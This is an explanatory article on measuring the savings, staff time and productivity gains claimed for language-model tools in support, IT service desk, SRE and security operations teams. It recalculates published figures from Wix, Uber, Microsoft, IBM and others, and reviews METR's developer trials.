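# Language-model tools for operations teams: measuring savings, staff time and claimed productivity gains

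## Operations work, the tools, and three meanings of "saving"

Operations teams keep an organisation's services running and respond when something goes wrong. They include customer support staff, the IT service desk, engineers who repair failing systems and analysts who look into security alerts. Much of their work is reading, searching and writing. Someone reads a complaint or an alert, looks for a similar case or the right page of a manual, decides what to do and writes down what happened. Language models, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do a fair amount of this work, and companies have spent several years building them into these teams' tools.

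Many of those companies then publish figures for their savings. Microsoft, for instance, reported in 2026 that software of this kind was saving its engineers over 20,000 hours a month. How meaningful such a figure is depends on what work the hours came from and what the company means by "saving".

### Four kinds of team

Customer support teams help a company's customers by phone, chat or email. Their unit of work is the ticket, a recorded request for help. A customer who writes three times about one refund may generate one ticket or three, depending on how the company set up its software, so two companies' figures for cost per ticket may not be comparable. Call centres have long used "agent" for the person who handles a ticket. That word now also refers to a type of software, so "support worker" is a clearer term for a person who handles tickets, alerts or incidents.

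An IT service desk does similar work for an organisation's own employees, who forget passwords, break laptops and need access to systems. It also organises its work by ticket, and tickets spend much of their time waiting. *Genie* (Zhu, Fu and Li, 2024) reports that Uber's engineers ask one another for help in internal chat channels about 45,000 times a month. The person asking waits for an engineer, who asks for more detail, and then both wait again, sometimes for several rounds. In such a case, active time (the minutes a person works on the ticket) might be ten minutes, while elapsed time (from opening to closing, including waiting) is a day. A tool can shorten either one without changing the other.

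On-call engineers take turns being reachable at all hours in case a running system fails. Many companies call this work site reliability engineering, or SRE. The unit here is the incident, a ticket about a failure in a running system. An incident usually starts with an alert, an automatic message that some measurement looks wrong, and dozens of alerts can belong to one incident. One incident may take a single engineer five minutes or keep twenty people up all night, so a monthly average depends heavily on a few bad nights. *AI in SRE*, which Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues based on their work at Google, describes how engineers can lose much of the early part of an incident searching dashboards and logs for what the alert means.

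In security operations, the unit is the alert. Analysts in a security operations centre (SOC) watch an organisation's networks and computers for signs of attack. They first triage each alert, deciding whether it is real and how urgent it is. Many alerts are false alarms, and analysts spend substantial time establishing that nothing happened. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) start from this problem in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, which reports interviews with 25 SOC practitioners. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) found that 70 percent of respondents report the number of incidents handled, the most common measure for the tenth year running. This number is a weak guide to performance, because it could rise either when a team catches more attacks or when attackers try harder.

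### An invented service desk

The arithmetic from here on uses a worked example of an invented desk. The figures are also invented, and are round so that anyone can check the sums by hand.

| The invented service desk | |
|---|---|
| Support workers | 27 |
| Available hours per worker per month | 140 |
| Available hours, whole desk, per month | 3,780 |
| Tickets per month | 12,000 |
| Active time per ticket | 15 minutes |
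| Active time on tickets per month | 3,000 hours |
| Fully loaded cost per available hour | $45 |
| Staff cost per month | $170,100 |

An available hour is an hour when a person is at work, excluding leave and sickness. Fully loaded cost means pay plus taxes, benefits and other employment costs. The desk has 780 available hours a month that do not go on tickets. Staff spend some of them in meetings and training, and some waiting for tickets, which arrive at an uneven rate.

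### Three kinds of tool

The first kind answers the requester directly. Uber's Genie, which Zhu and colleagues built, is one example. When someone posts a question in a chat channel, Genie searches the company's internal documents for related passages and sends them to a language model, with instructions to answer only from those passages and link to the source. The requester can then mark the question as resolved, ask a follow-up or call in a person.

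When the answer is right, the requester does not wait and no support worker spends time on the ticket. A requester given a wrong answer may act on it and come back with a worse problem, or reach a support worker late and have to explain everything again. Companies often count deflections, meaning requests that end without reaching a person, including those where the requester gave up. In a survey of 3,566 customers by the research firm Gartner (2026), 87 percent thought it essential that companies using these tools offer access to a person.

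Tools of the second kind leave the ticket with the support worker and draft or suggest things such as a reply, a summary of a long thread, a query for searching the logs or an incident report. A Google system intercepts an alert before it reaches the engineer, spends about two minutes gathering recent changes, similar past incidents and possible causes, and attaches them with links to the evidence. The system is read-only. In the interviews by Thurner and colleagues, report writing came out as one of the most useful and feasible applications. One practitioner described giving a model the manual for an unfamiliar network device and then the device's log, which was too long to read by hand.

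Somebody has to read a tool's draft, and it may be wrong. Rework is the time spent finding and correcting a tool's wrong output. A SOC manager in the same interviews had a model that kept flagging the nightly backups as suspicious, because it had no information about them and large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night look like data theft. Skipping the check appears to save time, but Crowley sees the larger danger in analysts accepting output they can't challenge.

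An AI agent, the third kind, is software built on a language model that takes steps by itself, such as querying logs or proposing a fix. Papapanagiotou and colleagues set out a scale for Google of how much an agent may do, starting at fully manual work. At the second level, the software investigates and a person does the rest. At the third, it can also carry out a change, but only after a person approves the plan. At the fourth, it acts alone in specific, well-defined situations. At the top level, it manages an incident from start to finish, trying a second fix if the first one fails. Malesevic and Heiser report in *AI in SRE* that Google's agents also do more modest work, writing handover notes between shifts and first drafts of the report that follows an incident.

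An AI agent could save an engineer most of the work of an investigation, and perhaps a night's sleep. But a faulty action in a live system can cause an outage faster and more widely than a human mistake would. Suppose an agent saves 20 minutes on each of 100 incidents in a month, or about 33 hours, but also makes one change that takes six engineers six hours to undo. Undoing it takes 36 hours of staff time, which is more than the agent saved, but a count of only the 100 good outcomes would leave this out.

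People who work with these tools disagree about whether they reduce work on balance. The *SRE Report* (2026), an annual survey of reliability engineers and their managers by the monitoring company Catchpoint, found that 49 percent said AI had reduced their repetitive work, 35 percent saw no change and 16 percent said it had increased. According to LogicMonitor's summary of the survey, 60 percent of directors reported a reduction, but only 38 percent of individual contributors did. The survey collected opinions and did not time any work. Catchpoint's explanation for the gap, which seems plausible, is that managers get quicker summaries and shorter meetings while engineers do the checking. If so, whether a company concludes that the tools saved time depends partly on whom it asks.

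Use is widespread in some of these teams and patchy elsewhere. Crowley found that 79 percent of 444 security operations respondents use AI or machine-learning tools, which include older software as well as language models, but only 36 percent have made them part of a defined workflow. The other 43 percent use them informally, which leaves a company with little record of what the tools did. Use is far lower among businesses generally. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) used a US Census Bureau survey with about 117,000 responses and found that around 18 percent of firms use AI. Of those, 41 percent use it in IT, or roughly 7 percent of all firms, and "IT" covers much more than the service desk. Most firms are small, which explains much of the gap between the two surveys.

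### Three things a saving can mean

The first meaning of "saving" is less active time per ticket. Suppose the invented desk gets a tool that drafts replies, and the average falls from 15 minutes to 13. Two minutes on each of 12,000 tickets is 400 hours a month, or $18,000 at $45 an hour, which is the figure presentations tend to show.

The 400 hours a month come in pieces of two minutes per ticket. Each of the 27 support workers handles about 444 tickets a month, or 22 a day over twenty working days, and so gains about 44 minutes a day. If nobody reorganises the work, that time goes into slightly longer gaps between tickets. The work may be calmer and the queue may move faster, which are real benefits, but nobody has been freed to do anything else. A capacity saving means staff hours freed for other work, with no fall in spending. To get one, a manager has to combine the short gaps into longer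 blocks, for example by taking two people off the queue every afternoon to fix the faults behind the most common tickets.

Average active time per ticket can rise even when a tool saves the desk hours. Suppose instead that a tool answers requesters and properly resolves 3,000 easy tickets a month, which used to take support workers five minutes each. That saves them 250 hours a month. The 9,000 tickets left are harder, so the average rises to over 18 minutes, and anyone looking only at that figure would conclude that the tool had slowed the desk down.

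HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry, has had to define these terms carefully because government departments must report their savings to it. Its *Government Efficiency Framework* (2025) gives an example close to the invented desk. Ten staff process 100 customer queries an hour, a new IT system raises that to 150, and the budget stays the same. The gain has a monetary value, but HM Treasury classes it as non-cash-releasing because spending has not fallen. At a service desk, the extra capacity is worth something only if there are 50 more queries an hour to answer, and the desk does not control how many requests it gets for help with things like forgotten passwords.

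A cashable saving is a fall in what the organisation pays out. A UK government technical note on earlier efficiency figures uses nearly the same test, a direct reduction in a department's budget, all other things being equal. At the invented desk, the monthly staff cost is $170,100 both before and after the tool, even if a manager has put all 400 hours to good use. The price of the tool therefore increases total spending. Spending falls only when the company does not replace someone who leaves, or when overtime or an outside contract shrinks. The 400 hours also do not translate directly into three fewer posts, because the desk still needs enough people at its busiest time.

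HM Treasury treats the difference between the two as a choice between keeping output level and cutting the budget, and keeping the budget and accepting more output. Gartner (2026) surveyed heads of customer service about much the same decision and found that 31 percent had made or were planning AI-driven layoffs of frontline staff through early 2027. That figure includes layoffs that were only planned. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports AI-related falls in employment in only 2 percent of firms, though across every kind of work and not just customer service. The tools also cost money. A second survey by Gartner (2026), of 199 service and support leaders, found spending on AI up 38 percent while overall service budgets rose 2 percent.

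Spending can also fall when the tool has saved nothing. A company that announces an AI tool, cuts five posts and lets the queue double has reduced its payroll. HM Treasury would not count that as an efficiency, because its definition requires that outputs and outcomes be maintained. It also wants savings to be net of what they cost to deliver. Both conditions seem right for a private company too, if the aim is to measure the tool's effect.

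### Saved compared with what?

Each of these savings is the difference between two numbers, only one of which can be measured. The other is the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same work in the same period without the tool.

Suppose the invented desk averaged 15 minutes per ticket in March, introduced the drafting tool in April and averaged 13 minutes in June. The tool may not account for the whole two-minute drop, because by June three people who joined in January had learned the job and someone had repaired the password page that used to produce long, confused tickets. If the desk would have reached 13.5 minutes by June without the tool, the tool saved half a minute per ticket, or 100 hours a month instead of 400. The simple before-and-after figure can also be too low. If a botched software update in June would have pushed the average up to 16 minutes without the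 tool, the tool saved three minutes per ticket, or 600 hours a month.

March is a baseline, a measurement from before the change. Companies often use the baseline as the counterfactual, which is correct only if nothing else changed in between. HM Treasury lists the two separately. It says a saving should be based on baseline costs, a "counterfactual spending profile" and what the department actually spent, and it accepts that the counterfactual may involve estimates and assumptions.

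Some people who put a question to a tool such as Genie would otherwise have asked an engineer, but others would have looked up the answer themselves, asked a colleague or not bothered. Only the questions that would have gone to an engineer save on-call time, and a log of questions answered does not separate them from the rest.

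## How published totals of saved hours are calculated

A company can publish a total of saved hours without timing anyone's work. It counts how often people used the tool, estimates what share of those uses helped, and multiplies by the minutes that a helpful use supposedly saves:

hours saved = uses × share judged helpful × minutes saved per helpful use ÷ 60

Suppose a drafting tool writes a reply to each of the 12,000 tickets a service desk receives in a month. Support workers mark half of the drafts as helpful, and the manager thinks each helpful draft saves four minutes. The total saving is then 6,000 × 4 = 24,000 minutes, or 400 hours. If the manager thinks the saving is six minutes, the total for the same drafts is 600 hours.

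The count of uses normally comes from the software's logs and is the most reliable of the three inputs. The share of uses rated helpful comes from people who clicked a button, and the minutes saved may be only an estimate.

### A total with its working shown

The clearest published example is *When AI Becomes Your On-Call Teammate*, a January 2026 blog post by an engineer at Wix, a website-building company. Wix runs more than 3,500 data pipelines, scheduled programs that collect and process data, and some of them fail every day. When one failed, an engineer used to open several systems, search the logs for the relevant line and trace the error to a recent code change. Wix's AI agent, AirBot, now does much of this when an alert arrives. It reads the logs and the code, posts a probable cause in the team's chat channel and sometimes drafts a fix for an engineer to approve. If a pipeline has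 stalled because another team's data is late, AirBot alerts that team instead.

Wix's figures cover 30 days, 30 team channels and 60 data engineers. AirBot completed 4,200 "successful flows", and 66 percent of the feedback was positive. Multiplying the two gives 2,772, which Wix rounds down to about 2,700 helpful runs. At 15 minutes saved per run, that comes to 675 hours a month, which Wix equates with about four full-time engineers.

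Wix says that a typical manual investigation takes about 45 minutes and that AirBot cuts at least 15 minutes from it, but it gives no measurements to support either number. Both may well be sensible, since the people who made the estimates do this work. However, an estimate of 10 minutes saved would have produced a published total of 450 hours, and nothing in the post would contradict that total either.

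Wix does not state how many runs were rated to produce the 66 percent figure. If engineers rated 420 of the 4,200 runs, about 277 ratings were positive, and Wix has assumed that the other 3,780 runs went equally well. Wix also does not define "successful", which probably means that the software finished its run, even if it named the wrong cause.

If each of the 4,200 failures would otherwise have taken an engineer 45 minutes, the 60 engineers would have spent 3,150 hours a month on them, or 52.5 hours each. That is about 30 percent of a full-time job, which is possible at a company with this many pipelines but seems high for people who also build things. If engineers used to ignore some of the alerts, or cleared several with one fix, the average failure took less than 45 minutes and AirBot had less time to save.

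AirBot drafted 180 code corrections, and engineers accepted 28 of them unchanged, a result that needs no estimate. Wix argues that many of the other 152 still helped by showing engineers a possible solution before they wrote their own, which seems likely enough. Still, 28 is about 1 percent of the 2,700 helpful runs, so nearly all of the 675 hours depend on ratings and on the assumed 15 minutes per run.

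### Where the minutes come from

Some companies publish the total hours saved but not the minutes saved per answer. In October 2024, Zhu and colleagues at Uber reported that Genie, the chat assistant for questions to on-call engineers, had answered over 70,000 questions since September 2023, with a "helpfulness rate" of 48.9 percent, and had saved an estimated 13,000 engineering hours. If they used the usual formula, those figures imply about 34,200 helpful answers and a saving of about 23 minutes for each. If they counted a saving for every answer, helpful or not, the figure is about 11 minutes.

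Twenty-three minutes seems long for the on-call engineer alone, who might need five or ten to answer a routine question in a chat channel. The estimate is more plausible if it also includes time saved for the person asking, who would otherwise have searched the documentation or lost track of their work. In that case, part of the saving may be elapsed time rather than active time.

Zhu and colleagues also do not state which of Genie's feedback buttons count towards the 48.9 percent. Users could choose "Resolved", "Helpful", "Not Helpful" or "Not Relevant", and "Helpful" meant that the answer had partly helped but the user needed more. If "Helpful" counts, an on-call engineer still had to do the work after some of the 34,200 answers. The percentage is out of date, as models have improved a great deal since 2024, but Wix used the same kind of calculation in 2026.

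Interviews are a better source for minutes saved than unsupported claims. *DECO* (Zhu, Demarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft system for building chat assistants that search a team's troubleshooting guides, past incidents and code. In interviews, on-call engineers said it cut the time to triage an incident by roughly 10 to 20 minutes. People misjudge their own time, often by a lot, but these engineers did the triage themselves. The paper does not use their estimates to calculate total hours saved. That was wise, because the estimates apply to incidents, and engineers also used the assistants for routine questions. The assistants had about 1,500 sessions a month in one part of Microsoft, and counting 15 minutes for each would give 375 hours a month but would treat the routine questions as triage.

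Another way is to list the tasks that the tool replaces and estimate each one. In Slack's *Empowering Engineers with AI*, the workplace-chat company estimates that its internal AI tools will save more than 10,000 engineering hours by the end of the year. More than 3,000 of these come from a bot that answers requests for help in over 25 channels. Slack lists what it took into account:

- finding information, which takes from a few minutes to a couple of hours
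- reading internal documentation, at 30 minutes for a medium-length document and up to 60 for a complex one
- understanding what the documents mean
- switching between programs
- turning the knowledge into code or action
- time lost to hallucinations (false statements that a language model presents as fact), which affect about 30 percent of interactions

The estimate of reading time saved looks too high. An engineer who needs one command from a long document searches for a keyword and reads a paragraph, which takes perhaps two minutes. A saving of 30 minutes is right only for someone who would otherwise have read the whole document. Adding the first three items separately also counts some minutes twice, because people usually find, read and understand information at the same time. Slack publishes no formula, so readers can't tell whether its total does this.

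Slack is right to count the hallucinations, though, and neither Wix nor Uber reports any such deduction. Including rework changes the formula:

net hours saved = (helpful uses × minutes saved − unhelpful uses × minutes lost) ÷ 60

Suppose 70 out of 100 interactions save 30 minutes each and the other 30 waste 20 minutes each. The net saving is 2,100 minutes minus 600, or 1,500. Without the deduction, the company would overstate the saving by 40 percent. Slack gives the share of interactions that waste time but not how many minutes each one wastes.

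### Who gives the ratings

Companies also use different thresholds for "helpful". Slack reports that users gave five stars to 30 percent of its bot's interactions, and takes five stars to mean that the bot helped resolve the problem. Wix counts positive feedback of any strength. Slack's share would presumably be higher if it also counted four stars. A helpful share of 66 percent at one company and 30 percent at another therefore does not show that the first has the better tool.

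Often only a few users rate anything. DECO's assistants received several hundred ratings, averaging 3.6 stars, and tens of thousands of messages, so there were at most a few ratings per hundred messages.

Gupta, Bhukar and colleagues (2025) published their survey response rate in *Scalable and Efficient Large-Scale Log Analysis with LLMs*, so readers can work out how much the missing responses matter. They built a tool for IBM's software support staff, who receive huge log files from customers whose software has failed. The tool groups similar log lines, uses language models to label the ones that suggest trouble, and produces reports for the support worker to start from. Over 15 months, staff ran it on 2,394 tickets across 70 products. An optional survey at the end of each session brought responses for 565 tickets, about 23.5 percent. Staff found the output useful for 46.72 percent of those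 565, or about 264 tickets.

Nobody knows whether the tool helped with the other 1,829 tickets. It was useful for 11 percent of all tickets if it helped with none of these, and for 87 percent if it helped with all of them. The true figure is surely well inside that range, but a company that applies the 47 percent to all tickets assumes that the tool helped people who skipped the survey as often as it helped those who answered.

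Gupta and colleagues think their respondents were unusually negative, because people are more likely to leave feedback after a bad experience. This tendency is well known, and it would put the true share above 47 percent. But they cite only general research on feedback and customer satisfaction, with no evidence about the staff who didn't answer. The bias could also run the other way. The survey came at the end of a session, so a support worker who lost patience halfway and went back to searching the logs by hand may never have seen it.

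The survey's question about time offered four answers: no savings, 1–5 minutes, 6–15 minutes and more than 30 minutes. There was no option for 16 to 30 minutes, so a support worker who saved 20 minutes had to choose an answer that was too low or too high, or skip the question. There was also no way to report lost time. Some expert users thought the tool did too much processing and told Gupta and colleagues that they could have diagnosed the problem themselves in the same time. For three products with very large log files, the tool slowed down and sometimes crashed. A support worker who had wasted half an hour on it could only answer "no savings".

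Gupta and colleagues report a saving of 316 hours, which they attribute to the ten products with the most positive feedback. Even if all 264 useful responses came from those products, the saving would be about 72 minutes per response. The top answer on the form was "more than 30 minutes", so the total depends heavily on how many minutes they assigned to it. They may instead have scaled the responses up to all 2,394 tickets, in which case about 1,120 tickets saved 17 minutes each. That is a much smaller saving per ticket, but it assumes that people who didn't respond had results similar to those who did.

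The abstract and an appendix also give a saving of $15,444 a month, without a calculation. Dividing $15,444 by 316 hours gives about $49 an hour, a believable cost for a support worker's time. But the 316 hours accumulated over 15 months, which is about 21 hours a month. At $49 an hour, those 21 hours are worth about $1,030. The most likely explanation is that someone treated the 15-month total as one month's. This is an inference from the division, not a statement by Gupta and colleagues, but if it's right, the published monthly saving is 15 times too large.

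### From forty people to a whole company

Some totals are based on the number of users instead of the number of uses. The company asks users how many hours a week the tool saves them, then multiplies the average by the number of users and the number of working weeks. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) does this for a plugin at Yahoo that gives AI coding assistants the company's own instructions for tasks such as deploying a service or responding to an incident. Of the 67 engineers who answered a survey in May 2026, 40 were active users, and they estimated that they saved an average of 2.6 hours a week. Multiplying that average by 238 installations and 48 weeks gives about 29,000 hours a year.

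Bakal calls this an illustrative projection and asks that anyone citing the work use the 2.6 hours instead. The paper also gives a range of 18,000 to 41,000 hours, based on the 95 percent confidence interval for the average, 1.6 to 3.6 hours. That range covers only the uncertainty from having 40 answers. It doesn't account for possible errors in respondents' estimates of their own savings, or for the fact that they were volunteers recruited through the plugin's own community channels rather than a random sample of the 238. Bakal lists both problems among the study's weaknesses.

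Three people, about 8 percent of active users, reported saving ten hours a week or more. Together they contributed at least 30 of the roughly 104 weekly hours that the whole group reported. Without them, the average is at most 2.0 hours and the yearly projection falls to about 23,000 hours. Some of them may really save ten hours, but three people are too few to support a projection that applies the group's average to every installation.

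The projection also counts every installation as a user, but eight of the 48 respondents who had installed the plugin had stopped using it. If the same share of the 238 installations were no longer in use, the projection would fall below 25,000 hours. The projection also covers 48 weeks, although the survey took place only 57 days after the project's code repository was started.

Even the 2.6 hours may not all come from the plugin. Around the time of the survey, half of the active users also got a more capable model in their AI assistant, which could have saved them time by itself, and there was no comparison group of similar engineers without the plugin. When Bakal asked what would happen if the plugin disappeared, 36 percent of active users said they wouldn't notice or would adjust with no measurable loss. That is hard to reconcile with saving hours every week, though perhaps these were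 mostly the people who reported small savings.

### Running totals and monthly rates

The meaning of a total of saved hours depends heavily on the period it covers, as Microsoft's published figures for Azure SRE Agent, its AI agent for incidents, show. On 18 November 2025, *Reimagining AI Ops with Azure SRE Agent* (vyomnagrani, 2025) reported that the agent had already saved Microsoft's product teams over 20,000 engineering hours. In March 2026, *Announcing general availability for the Azure SRE Agent* (Jain, 2026) reported over 20,000 hours "every month". On 5 April 2026, *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows* (AbdulAziz, 2026) reported more than 50,000 hours over the previous nine months.

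All three figures can be true only under fairly particular conditions. If the total was about 20,000 hours in mid-November and about 50,000 in early April, the teams saved about 30,000 hours in four and a half months. At 20,000 hours a month, they would have saved 90,000. Either the monthly rate was far lower for most of the winter and rose sharply shortly before Jain's post, or "more than 50,000" greatly understated the total, which would be unusual in a product announcement. The posts may also count different things, since AbdulAziz writes of "developer hours" saved on investigation and response, while the other two write of "engineering hours".

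A simpler explanation is that "every month" was a mistake. A later version of Microsoft's March announcement has the same sentence without those two words, which makes the figure a running total again instead of a monthly rate. The November and April figures are then easy to reconcile.

The March and April posts both report more than 35,000 incidents that Azure SRE Agent mitigated or handled autonomously. With that count, the March total of 20,000 hours works out to about 34 minutes per incident, and the April total of 50,000 hours to about 86. Either the March post repeated an old total for hours next to a new count of incidents, or the April total also includes incidents where the software only assisted an engineer. Neither post gives the minutes per incident used to calculate its total.

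By August 2026, Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) was reporting much larger numbers: over 3,000 internal services and more than 1.5 million incidents processed, with "up to 50%" resolved without a person. It gives no total for hours, and a total calculated from these figures would not mean much, because "up to 50%" is a maximum and nobody has shown that the newer incidents would have taken a person as long as the earlier ones. For example, multiplying half the incidents, 750,000, by 34 or 86 minutes gives anything from 425,000 to about 1.1 million hours.

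### Three minutes against 40.5 hours

AbdulAziz also reports that the team behind Azure App Service, which hosts websites and applications, has cut its time to mitigation to 3 minutes, from an average of 40.5 hours when only people did the work. Mitigation means stopping the harm to customers, which may happen well before anyone repairs the cause. An AI agent can restart a failed service faster than an engineer can respond, so the 3 minutes are credible, but the comparison with 40.5 hours is problematic.

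AbdulAziz doesn't state whether the two figures describe the same kinds of incident. They might not, because a team normally lets an AI agent act alone on familiar problems with a known remedy. People handle minor problems that can wait until after the weekend, and unfamiliar ones, which take longest.

In an invented set of 100 incidents, people mitigate 80 simple ones in half an hour each and the other 20 in 200 hours each, so the average is 40.4 hours, close to Microsoft's figure. An AI agent then takes over the 80 simple incidents and mitigates each in 3 minutes. It saves 27 minutes on each of them, and the average for all 100 falls from 40.4 hours to 40.0. Comparing 3 minutes with 40.4 hours, however, would suggest that it saved more than 40 hours per incident. A fair comparison would use the time people previously took on the same kinds of incident.

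The 40.5 hours are elapsed time, and Microsoft does not seem to have counted them as staff time. If each of the 35,000 incidents had saved 40 hours of work, its total would be 1.4 million hours rather than 50,000.

### How far the Wix figure can move

Wix published all three inputs, so readers can recalculate the total with different values. The table below varies the minutes saved per helpful run and the number of helpful runs. The first number in each cell is the monthly total from the usual formula. The number in brackets also subtracts 5 minutes for every unhelpful run, to allow for the time spent reading a diagnosis and finding that it's wrong. With Wix's own figures, this subtracts 125 hours for 1,500 unhelpful runs.

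| Helpful runs out of 4,200 | Unhelpful runs | 5 minutes saved | 10 minutes saved | 15 minutes saved | 20 minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 (Wix's figure) | 1,500 | 225 (100) | 450 (325) | 675 (550) | 900 (775) |
| 2,100 (half) | 2,100 | 175 (0) | 350 (175) | 525 (350) | 700 (525) |
| 1,400 (a third) | 2,800 | 117 (−117) | 233 (0) | 350 (117) | 467 (233) |

The 5 minutes are also an assumption, and the actual time lost could be lower or higher. An engineer who sees at a glance that AirBot is wrong loses a few seconds, while one who believes a convincing but false diagnosis may spend an hour in the wrong system. Using Wix's figures, the 675 hours saved would fall to zero if unhelpful runs wasted an average of 27 minutes each. That seems unlikely for a tool that engineers rate well, but a smaller loss is plausible, and Wix's calculation doesn't account for any.

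The table also favors Wix by counting every run as a failure that an engineer would otherwise have investigated. If half of the failures would have cleared up the next time the pipeline ran, without anyone looking, the 2,700 helpful runs would save about 338 hours instead of 675, at 15 minutes per avoided investigation. Engineers would still spend 125 hours reading the unhelpful diagnoses, so the net saving would be about 213 hours a month.

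## Measuring staff time, resolution and quality

Most published totals rely on estimated minutes. A company that doubts the estimates can measure the work instead, but every method leaves something out, and the cheapest one measures the wrong thing.

### Five ways to record time

Ticket software automatically records when each ticket opens and closes, and the difference is elapsed time. Suppose an employee served by the invented desk reports at 9:00 that a printer isn't working. A support worker picks up the ticket at 9:40, spends four minutes on it and asks which floor the printer is on. The employee answers at 14:00. The support worker sees the reply at 14:04, spends six more minutes and closes the ticket at 14:10. The ticket was open for 310 minutes and took ten minutes of work.

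If a drafting tool saves three of the support worker's ten minutes, elapsed time falls by 1 percent. If a chatbot instead asks about the floor at 9:01, and the answer is there when the support worker arrives at 9:40, the ticket closes at 9:50. Elapsed time falls by 84 percent, but the support worker still spends ten minutes on the ticket. Active time therefore can't be calculated from elapsed time using a fixed ratio.

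System logs give a closer measure of staff time. Software can record which ticket a person had on screen, for how long, and what they typed. Once an engineer has set this up, it covers the whole desk and costs little to run. But a ticket left open over lunch adds an hour to the recorded time, and work away from the screen, such as a walk to the printer, isn't recorded. A support worker with three chats open at once may log three minutes for every minute worked. Staff may also reasonably object to being monitored all day.

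Support workers can start a timer when they pick up a ticket and stop it when they put the ticket down, which captures work that no system records. If this takes ten seconds per ticket, timing all 12,000 tickets would take the desk 33 hours a month, so timing one week in each quarter makes more sense. People forget to stop timers, and they may work faster when they know that someone will look at the result.

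Work sampling, an old factory method, uses an observer or a pop-up message to record what people are doing at random moments. The share of those moments spent on tickets, multiplied by available hours, gives an estimate of total active time. At the invented desk, 400 such moments in a month (about 15 per support worker) would give an estimate of about 3,000 hours, give or take 150, which is precise enough to detect a 400-hour saving. At ten seconds per answer, the sampling would take little more than an hour of staff time in total. It can't show which kinds of ticket got faster, because it doesn't time individual tickets.

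Surveys are easy to run and can show why a task took as long as it did. They miss people who don't answer, who were the large majority in IBM's feedback survey. They also tend to mix how long a task took with how long it would have taken without the tool, which nobody has observed. The research group Epoch AI instead had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI tools would need to reproduce each of 7,524 changes to OpenAI's public Codex code. This removes the worker's own bias but counts hours for work that nobody would have done by hand.

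### Tickets per hour and minutes per ticket

Some companies and researchers report how many issues people resolve per hour instead of how long each issue takes. A 15 percent rise in the rate is a 13 percent fall in the time. At the invented desk, 15 minutes per ticket means four tickets per hour of active time. A 15 percent rise makes that 4.6, and 60 ÷ 4.6 is 13.04 minutes. In general, if the rate rises by a fraction r:

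fall in time per ticket = r ÷ (1 + r)

The 15 percent gain saves 391 of the desk's 3,000 hours. Applying the percentage directly to the hours gives 450, which is too high. The error grows with the gain. In HM Treasury's example, a rise from 100 queries an hour to 150 is 50 percent more output but 33 percent less time per query. A person who works three times as fast saves 67 percent of the time.

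The resolution rate also depends on which hours are counted. The hypothetical desk resolves four tickets per hour of active time but only 3.2 per available hour. If a tool takes two minutes off every ticket and no more tickets arrive, the rate per available hour stays at 3.2, and the tool appears to have saved no time.

### What people think they saved

The best evidence on how well people judge their own savings comes from programmers, whose work overlaps with that of on-call engineers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run in early 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The trial recruited 16 developers who had worked on large, mature software projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long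 each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. The developers earned $150 an hour and completed 246 tasks, which averaged two hours each. When they could use AI, most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Developers in the trial expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. Outside experts' predictions were further off, with economists predicting a 39 percent cut and machine-learning specialists 38 percent.

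Suppose a task took 119 minutes with AI. At the trial's average slowdown, it would have taken 100 minutes without AI. A developer who believes that AI cut the time by 20 percent thinks the task would have taken 149 minutes without it, and so reports saving 30 minutes when AI added 19.

The developers' records of their own time were sound. On the tasks with screen recordings, Becker and colleagues found a slowdown of 24 percent from the logged times and 25 percent from the length of the recordings. The developers also predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They went wrong when they compared their work with how it would have gone without the tool. A company can therefore ask staff how long a ticket took, ideally straight afterwards, but it shouldn't ask them how much time the tool saved.

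To see where the time went, the researchers labelled 143 hours of recordings by hand, in steps of about ten seconds, and had 84 hours left after discarding unreliable recordings. Few operations teams would have the staff time to do that. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted less than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. Some found that the work took less effort, which may explain why it felt faster. After the trial, 69 percent of the developers kept using Cursor.

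Sixteen people is a small group, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2 to 39 percent slower. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, re-analysed the public data and got a slowdown of 19 or 24 percent, depending on how one averages across tasks. Lijo also calculated that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3 to 82 percent of the tasks. The range is so wide because each task was done only once, with AI or without it. A company that claims its tool "saved time on 70 percent of tickets" has the same problem, because each ticket is also handled only once.

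### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with better tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI cut task time by 18 percent for the returning developers and 4 percent for the new ones. The intervals, which both include no effect, run from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower for the returning developers and from 15 percent faster to 9 percent slower for the new ones.

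The researchers don't trust these numbers and think the true speed-up was probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, presumably the ones where it helped most. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. The lower pay of $50 an hour probably made these problems worse. An outside re-analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimated a 6 percent speed-up overall and 12 percent on tasks developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This fits the idea that the missing tasks would have raised the average.

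Timekeeping also became harder. Developers who gave a task to an AI agent often did something unrelated while it ran, and then didn't know how much time to log for the first task. On-call engineers who hand investigations to an AI agent will have the same trouble timing their work.

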